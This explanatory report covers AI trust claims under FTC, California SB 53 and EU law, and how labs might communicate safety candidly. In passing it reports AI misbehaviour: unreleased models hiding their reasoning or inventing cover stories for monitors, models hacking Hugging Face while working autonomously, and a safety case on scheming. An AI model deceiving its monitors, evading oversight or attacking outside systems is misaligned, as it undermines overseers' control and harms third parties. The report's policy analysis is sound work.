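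### A claim of "zero" bias

The FTC has already concluded a case about a claim that a hiring vendor might make. IntelliVision advertised its facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked the evidence for this. It also alleged that IntelliVision, which claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, had used images of about 100,000 people and variations of those images.

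IntelliVision settled, and the order became final in January 2025. It bars the company from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance for different groups, and requires reliable testing before the company makes claims about either. The settlement was not a court ruling on the allegations and included no fine.

The FTC could have established deception by showing that IntelliVision lacked a reasonable basis for saying its software was unbiased, without proving that the software was biased. This is very useful with AI, because outsiders often can't test a system but a regulator can demand to see the company's tests.

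### The investigation of the AI labs

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the investigation also covers METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. An investigator checking whether a lab's outside testing is genuine would have to examine the tester too, though the FTC has not accused METR of anything.

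The FTC then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. The FTC could use these to compare what a company told customers with what it knew at the time.

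On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An agency spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that day. It had warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design, and that it expected to keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. OpenAI had said in response to its subpoena that safety "remains a top priority" and that it would engage constructively (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

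The FTC has not found that any of these organisations broke the law. It uses subpoenas like these to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue, and many investigations end without a case. Eight states have sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. They allege, but have not proved, that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### California's law on safety frameworks

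The FTC's test applies to any product, but California has a law specifically about what AI developers say about catastrophic risk. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't cover a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly.

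California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, and how it uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

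Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. A system card can serve as the report. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. Companies may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe the type of material removed and keep that material for five years.

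SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike the FTC's test, the law makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California Assembly analysis, the legislature added this exception late and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

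The ban may encourage companies to say less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that a company can avoid the risk of making a misleading statement about catastrophe by not discussing catastrophe at all. The required reports limit this, because a large developer must include its risk assessments in them. But its chief executive doesn't have to be frank in an interview, where a vague answer is safer than a specific one. The good-faith exception probably reduces this problem, but it also protects some careless statements.

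### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The first public dispute under SB 53 began within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classified it as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* that it does not deploy a model that reaches this level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework also required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

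OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company argued that these extra safeguards apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card it published with the model.

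Critics said the wording was clear. Before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had concluded that a High cybersecurity rating "probably" triggered the safeguards for large-scale internal use. That conclusion fits the critics' reading better than OpenAI's, but the word "probably" suggests that the text was not perfectly clear.

The evidence on autonomy is mixed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports that the model completed 12 of 15 simulated cyberattacks, and that its steady progress through long operations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". That improvement doesn't mean the model had reached the level that mattered. When the security company Irregular tested whether the model could plan and carry out attacks in several stages, the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and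 relied on substitute tests, so the fact that its tests did not demonstrate this autonomy is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The ambiguity would matter less under the FTC's approach, since a seller is liable if any reasonable reading of its claim is false. Under SB 53, OpenAI could argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but that exception does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework. If the critics are right about what the framework required in February, a clarification issued with the model would not excuse OpenAI from complying with it.

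It may also matter which document is legally binding. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* uses SB 53's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher complains that Anthropic similarly keeps detailed voluntary commitments in one policy and has a thinner framework for legal compliance. She writes for the Midas Project, so she is hardly neutral, but the problem is real, because people may trust a company for its strict policy when the law enforces only the lenient one.

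In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding has become public since. The issue returned in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these models had apparently worked independently for days, so OpenAI's February argument would not easily excuse missing safeguards for them. This doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same.

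Some experts thought the July models had even reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not directly answer Nolan's questions about this and said it was conducting a review. The founder of the Midas Project acknowledged that this wording, too, was open to dispute.

### Trust marks in Europe

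The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans some practices whether or not they mislead anyone. These include displaying a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation, and falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. The ban would cover a vendor that copied a real certifier's badge onto its website. It is less clear whether it would cover a vendor that designed its own "Trusted AI" badge, since that vendor might not need anyone's authorisation.

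The directive's general rules are broader. They prohibit presenting even correct information in a way likely to deceive the average consumer into a decision she would not otherwise have made, and they also cover important omissions. But they protect only consumers. Someone who pays for an app to improve her CV is covered, while an employer buying a hiring tool has to rely on a separate, less detailed directive on misleading advertising.

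For sustainability labels, the EU has closed the gap that lets sellers invent their own marks. Since 27 September 2026, under Directive 2024/825, a trader may not show consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority established it or it is based on a certification scheme. The scheme must:

- be open on fair terms to every trader that can meet its requirements
- consult experts and other interested parties about those requirements
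- have procedures for suspending or withdrawing the label
- have an independent third party monitor compliance.

The same directive bars traders from making an environmental claim about a whole product when the claim is true of only one part. It also bars them from presenting something the law requires of every product in a category, such as compulsory CE marking, as a special feature of their own.

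Similar rules for AI marks would stop vendors from awarding themselves badges. It would also help to ban claims that generalize one good result to the whole product, so that a tool could not be advertised simply as "fair" because it treats names equally. Someone might argue that the directive already covers a fairness badge on a consumer app, because its definition of a sustainability label includes social characteristics and its preamble mentions equal treatment. Whether a court would agree is uncertain.

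These rules would not guarantee that a mark is informative. The lax certifier in the earlier example, which approved 60% of bad tools, could still meet them with fair terms, expert advisers and an independent monitor. To exclude it, the law would also need to set a minimum standard for the tests or require certifiers to measure their error rates.

### The ban on manipulative AI

Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

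This ban applies to what an AI system does, so it doesn't cover trust claims made in a badge, a press release or a system card. It could apply to a vendor's sales chatbot that deceived a customer, but buying a mediocre hiring tool as a result might not count as significant harm. For most claims about AI products, European regulators would have to use ordinary consumer and advertising law.

### True claims that still mislead

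Companies can gain undeserved trust without breaking any of these rules. Under the FTC's statement, not every omission is deceptive, even when the missing information would help buyers. Suppose a vendor runs 20 fairness tests and its tool passes 12. If the vendor publishes only those 12 under the heading "Our fairness test results", readers may reasonably think they are seeing everything, and the FTC could object. If the heading is "Twelve fairness tests our tool passed", the vendor has a better defence, even though many employers would probably come away with the same impression.

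Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" would also be hard to challenge. It matched the company's best estimate, and SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

Other ways of building trust imply nothing that a court could call false. A list of principles on a label or an uninformative explanation of a score may be true and still raise trust, as the earlier experiments suggest.

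The rule on puffery may also be too lenient on claims about AI. In the earlier GPT-3 experiment, most people who were told that the chatbot was caring believed it. If most users take a claim like "a chatbot that cares about you" seriously, it isn't puffery by the FTC's own definition, though a lawyer might call it harmless exaggeration. Somebody would still have to bring a case and produce a survey showing that users take the claim seriously.

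There are good reasons not to outlaw every selective truth. All advertising is selective, and few people would read a complete disclosure. A ban would also give regulators great power over what companies may say about disputed scientific questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is.

The FTC found a narrower solution for home insulation. Sellers had no standard way to measure how well it worked, so buyers could not compare products. The FTC required sellers to use a specific test and disclose the result, called the R-value, in their advertising, instead of judging advertisements one at a time. It based this general duty on unfairness, so it did not have to show that each seller's silence was deceptive. A regulator could do the same for hiring tools by requiring every vendor to report the results of the same fairness tests. It would first have to choose tests that predict how tools treat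 real applicants, because vendors would soon build their tools to pass whichever tests it chose.

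## How can AI labs talk about safety without manufacturing trust?

An AI lab knows more about its models than anyone else, makes more money when people trust them, and writes much of what the public reads about their safety. This conflict of interest was unusually strong in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Investors can take "We take safety seriously" to mean that nothing will go wrong, while governments can take it to mean that the lab would stop if something did.

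### When staff believe something else

In November, the Axios reporter Mills (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought this was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

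OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

None of this shows that either company lied. The doubts were about unreleased models, and a lab can honestly call its current product safe enough while its staff worry about the next one. Some leaders had also voiced alarm in public. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

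A lab's public statement misleads people when it implies agreement among staff that doesn't exist. If a lab writes "We are confident that we can control our models", readers will assume that the people who test the models are confident too. If half the testers disagreed, the sentence would mislead readers even if the chief executive believed it. Readers may also assume that "our models" includes the ones the lab uses internally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was heavily using a model internally that it had no plans to release.

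Fortune (2026) quoted an insider as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true, the gap is more worrying, because senior staff have probably seen more of the evidence. But this is one person's impression, and Mills's sources can't show how many of their colleagues agree.

### Naming a stopping point in advance

Before a lab tests a model, it can announce what it will do if the model gets a particular result. For example, it might promise to delay the release of a model that completes more than two of 20 simulated cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar practice for auditors, called pre-registration. Scientists who pre-register a study write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results, so they can't later choose the criteria that suit them.

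A lab that sets its release rule in advance may have to hold back a harmless model because it chose a poor test months earlier. The rule's weakness is that the lab can change it. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cybersecurity capabilities. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rulebook, which it called outdated. Two weeks later it announced that Astra had reached the critical threshold and would soon be widely available, with its strongest cyber capabilities limited at first to trusted testers.

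The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, so it was more than publicity. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company improved the rule or adjusted it to fit a model it wanted to sell. A lab could reduce this suspicion by applying a loosened rule only to models it has not yet started training.

Lawyers may also discourage precise promises. The design company ZURB cites a lawyer who told TechCrunch that a too-specific promise becomes a deceptive-marketing claim if the lab breaks it. ZURB also reports that when Guidelight AI Standards graded five labs' published plans for containing their models, the best score was 3 out of 5.

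### An argument that critics can take apart

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, each backed by evidence, much like the eight claims in Anthropic's Risk Report. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

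Google DeepMind published a safety case about whether its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Its argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm this way, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, challenged both premises. They disputed the need for stealth by citing the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage shows that ordinary controls can miss a disastrous change even when nobody hides it. The example is not decisive, because the update was an accident, and a scheming model would have to get a harmful change past its reviewers on purpose.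 On the second premise, Barrett and colleagues thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack these abilities in real use.

Critics could not have disputed the bare claim "Our model is safe" in this much detail. But the review took six people about a day a week for three months, and it covered only one round of criticism of one argument about one danger. A lab that wants to release a model next month won't wait that long. Barrett and colleagues also worried that published criticism might discourage labs from sharing their safety cases.

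The main weakness of safety cases is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI tend to start only once the model exists. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not just because the engines passed tests. OpenAI has partly accepted this point. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, though it describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

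### Saying how hard the auditor looked

Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of outside assurance, so that readers know how much confidence an audit can support. Brundage works at AVERI, a think tank that promotes audits of AI labs. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he writes that AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not mainly aim to be an auditor.

| Level | Time and access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
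|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with use of the model and some private information | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years, with authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
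| 4, very high | Continuous, with several audit teams and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, they recommended level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible.

Two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report show why such levels would help. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much deeper access for its November review of automated research. Anthropic had by then given up its veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but could still redact non-public information.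 "METR reviewed our report" would be true of both reviews, but with a stated level, readers would know which kind they were getting.

The weakness is that a level describes how deeply the auditor looked, not what she found. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a lab's safeguards are terrible. Customers might easily mistake "Level 3" for a good grade, so a lab should never quote the level without the finding. A favourable finding about one product may also be weak evidence about riskier models that the lab uses internally.

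### Who picks and pays the auditor?

Even an auditor with a fixed fee may soften her findings if she hopes the lab will hire her again. Brundage and colleagues mention several other ways to pay auditors, including through insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. In one version of the fund, every lab would contribute, and the regulator would assign an accredited auditor and pay her regardless of what she found.

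Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But they have much less reason to care about losses above their policy limits, where the worst AI disasters would fall. A regulator could consider those losses, but it might face political pressure or assign someone who doesn't understand the technology. Qualified auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. They found little evidence on how well the alternatives work and did not recommend one.

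A lab with no financial ties to its auditor can still choose the auditor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for its November assessment, but Anthropic chose METR.

### Letting staff object

Mills's sources spoke to a reporter, and the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon quit in a post on X that called for a pause in development. Staff who object in these ways may risk their careers, and the public still doesn't learn how many colleagues agree with them. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected whistleblowing channels, and even bounties, to help auditors find what a company has withheld. An employee could tell the auditor that a published result left out some failed tests, and the auditor could ask for the logs.

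An auditor could also ask all the relevant staff whether they agree with an important safety claim before the lab publishes it. The lab would then include the results with the claim, for example "Of 240 safety staff, 150 agreed, 50 disagreed and 40 did not answer." Such figures would have helped readers of Mills's report.

These channels can leak secrets, and auditors would have to spend time on mistaken or malicious complaints. Staff also have reasons to keep quiet. Many experts in the field own shares in AI companies and could lose money by damaging public confidence, and anonymity is hard to protect if only three people know about a flaw.

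### Testing a message before publishing it

A lab can test whether a message helps people tell a sound model from an unsound one. It would need two models whose quality it already knows, such as a sound one and an older one with a serious flaw. The usual communications staff would write about each as favourably as the facts allow. Each reader would see one message and decide whether to rely on that model for a particular task, with a little money at stake. The results might look like this:

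| Message | Would rely on the sound model | Would rely on the flawed model | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| "We test our models rigorously" | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Specific test results | 64% | 35% | 29 |

As with the 100 hiring tools, choosing the message with the higher average trust would mean choosing the wrong one, because only the specific results help readers avoid the flawed model. With 400 readers in each group, chance alone could shift the difference between groups by about seven points either way.

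The lab already knows that the vague sentence can't help readers tell the two models apart, because it is the same for both. The experiment is more useful for detailed messages that mention the flaw, because readers may still overlook it. It matters who writes the messages, because if an unusually scrupulous researcher described the flawed model, the lab would learn little about its normal announcements. The lab should also ask readers what they think the message covers.

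This method can't reveal flaws that nobody knows about. A lab could also misuse it to find the most persuasive wording, so labs should publish the results for every version they tried.

### From a slogan to a claim

Instead of "Our models undergo rigorous safety testing before release", a lab could write something like this:

"Three testers from an outside company spent 15 days trying to get the public version of our model to help with cyberattacks. We chose the company and paid it a fixed fee. It made 2,000 attempts and succeeded in 14 (0.7%). We had said beforehand that we would delay the release if the rate was above 1%. The company did not test attacks spread over several conversations, or the version our own staff use."

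Readers know the scope of the test, who did it, what they found and what they left out. The testing company could contradict the lab if any of this were false. Readers can also disagree with the lab, which the vague sentence gave them no basis to do. They might decide that its limit is too high, since at a rate of 0.7%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would expect about seven successes.

### When a warning is also an advertisement

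Even a lab's warnings about AI can manufacture trust and help sell its product. A lab that calls its model too dangerous to release implies that the model is extraordinarily capable and that the lab is responsible. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press suggested that the companies stood to gain political influence before the US midterm elections and money from their stock market listings. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, such as AI in warfare. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that both labs had called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to go public within the same fortnight.

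Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The pause is better evidence of sincerity than a speech because it was costly.

The dispute is sharpest when a lab withholds a model. Critics can't show that the lab is exaggerating the danger, because they can't test the model. But they can cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI initially withheld in 2019 for fear of misuse. The company released the full version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A lab that withholds a model may also give up less than it seems to, since it can still use the model for its own research.

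The labs have much better evidence of danger now than OpenAI had in 2019. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack, and that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hack shows that an unreleased model can do harm, though the proof is evidence only of capability. Labs also don't always claim that a withheld model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic, for example, told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it had never intended to release.

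A company's warning about its own model can be both profitable and true. Readers can scrutinize it as they would a reassurance, and ask whether the lab would have said the same thing about a harmless model. If the lab is withholding the model, it can help readers answer that by letting outsiders test it and publish what they find.

### The price of candour

A lab might object that following these proposals would make it look worse than a rival that kept quiet. Advertisers who admit to using AI-generated pictures face a similar penalty. Brundage and colleagues warn that reports of safety incidents can cause a media backlash, which gives labs a reason to hide problems and assessors a reason to soften their conclusions.

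Restraint can also lose a lab business. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after Anthropic held out on safety grounds. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, though it said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

Suppose two labs have 50 customers each, and each discovers a serious flaw in its model. If only one lab reports its flaw, it loses 10 customers to the other. If both report, customers have no reason to switch, and each lab keeps its 50. Whatever its rival does, a lab ends up with 10 more customers by staying silent. Both therefore stay silent and keep their 50 customers. They would have kept the same number if both had reported, and the customers would have known about the flaws.

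A reporting rule changes this if the penalty for hiding a flaw is large enough. If regulators catch one hidden flaw in four, the penalty has to be worth more than 40 customers to outweigh the 10 a lab gains by staying silent. The example may exaggerate the problem, because a silent lab can lose more trust later if outsiders expose the flaw. It also assumes that bad news doesn't put customers off AI altogether.

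Common rules would need to define a reportable incident, set one reporting deadline for all labs and require them to say how hard they looked for incidents, so that a lab couldn't seem safe by not looking. Some of this already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some regulatory frameworks, including one from the European Commission, require companies to explain in their reports why they went ahead with a release. Speaking for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and called for mandatory national safety requirements. A lab that feared losing customers to less careful rivals would want such rules, but so would a large lab that could afford to comply more easily than its smaller competitors.

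National rules would not reach every competitor. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Labs might also start reporting only what the official form requires. The form could therefore end with an open question about what else the lab knows that would worry a reader, and the auditor could ask the staff the same question.
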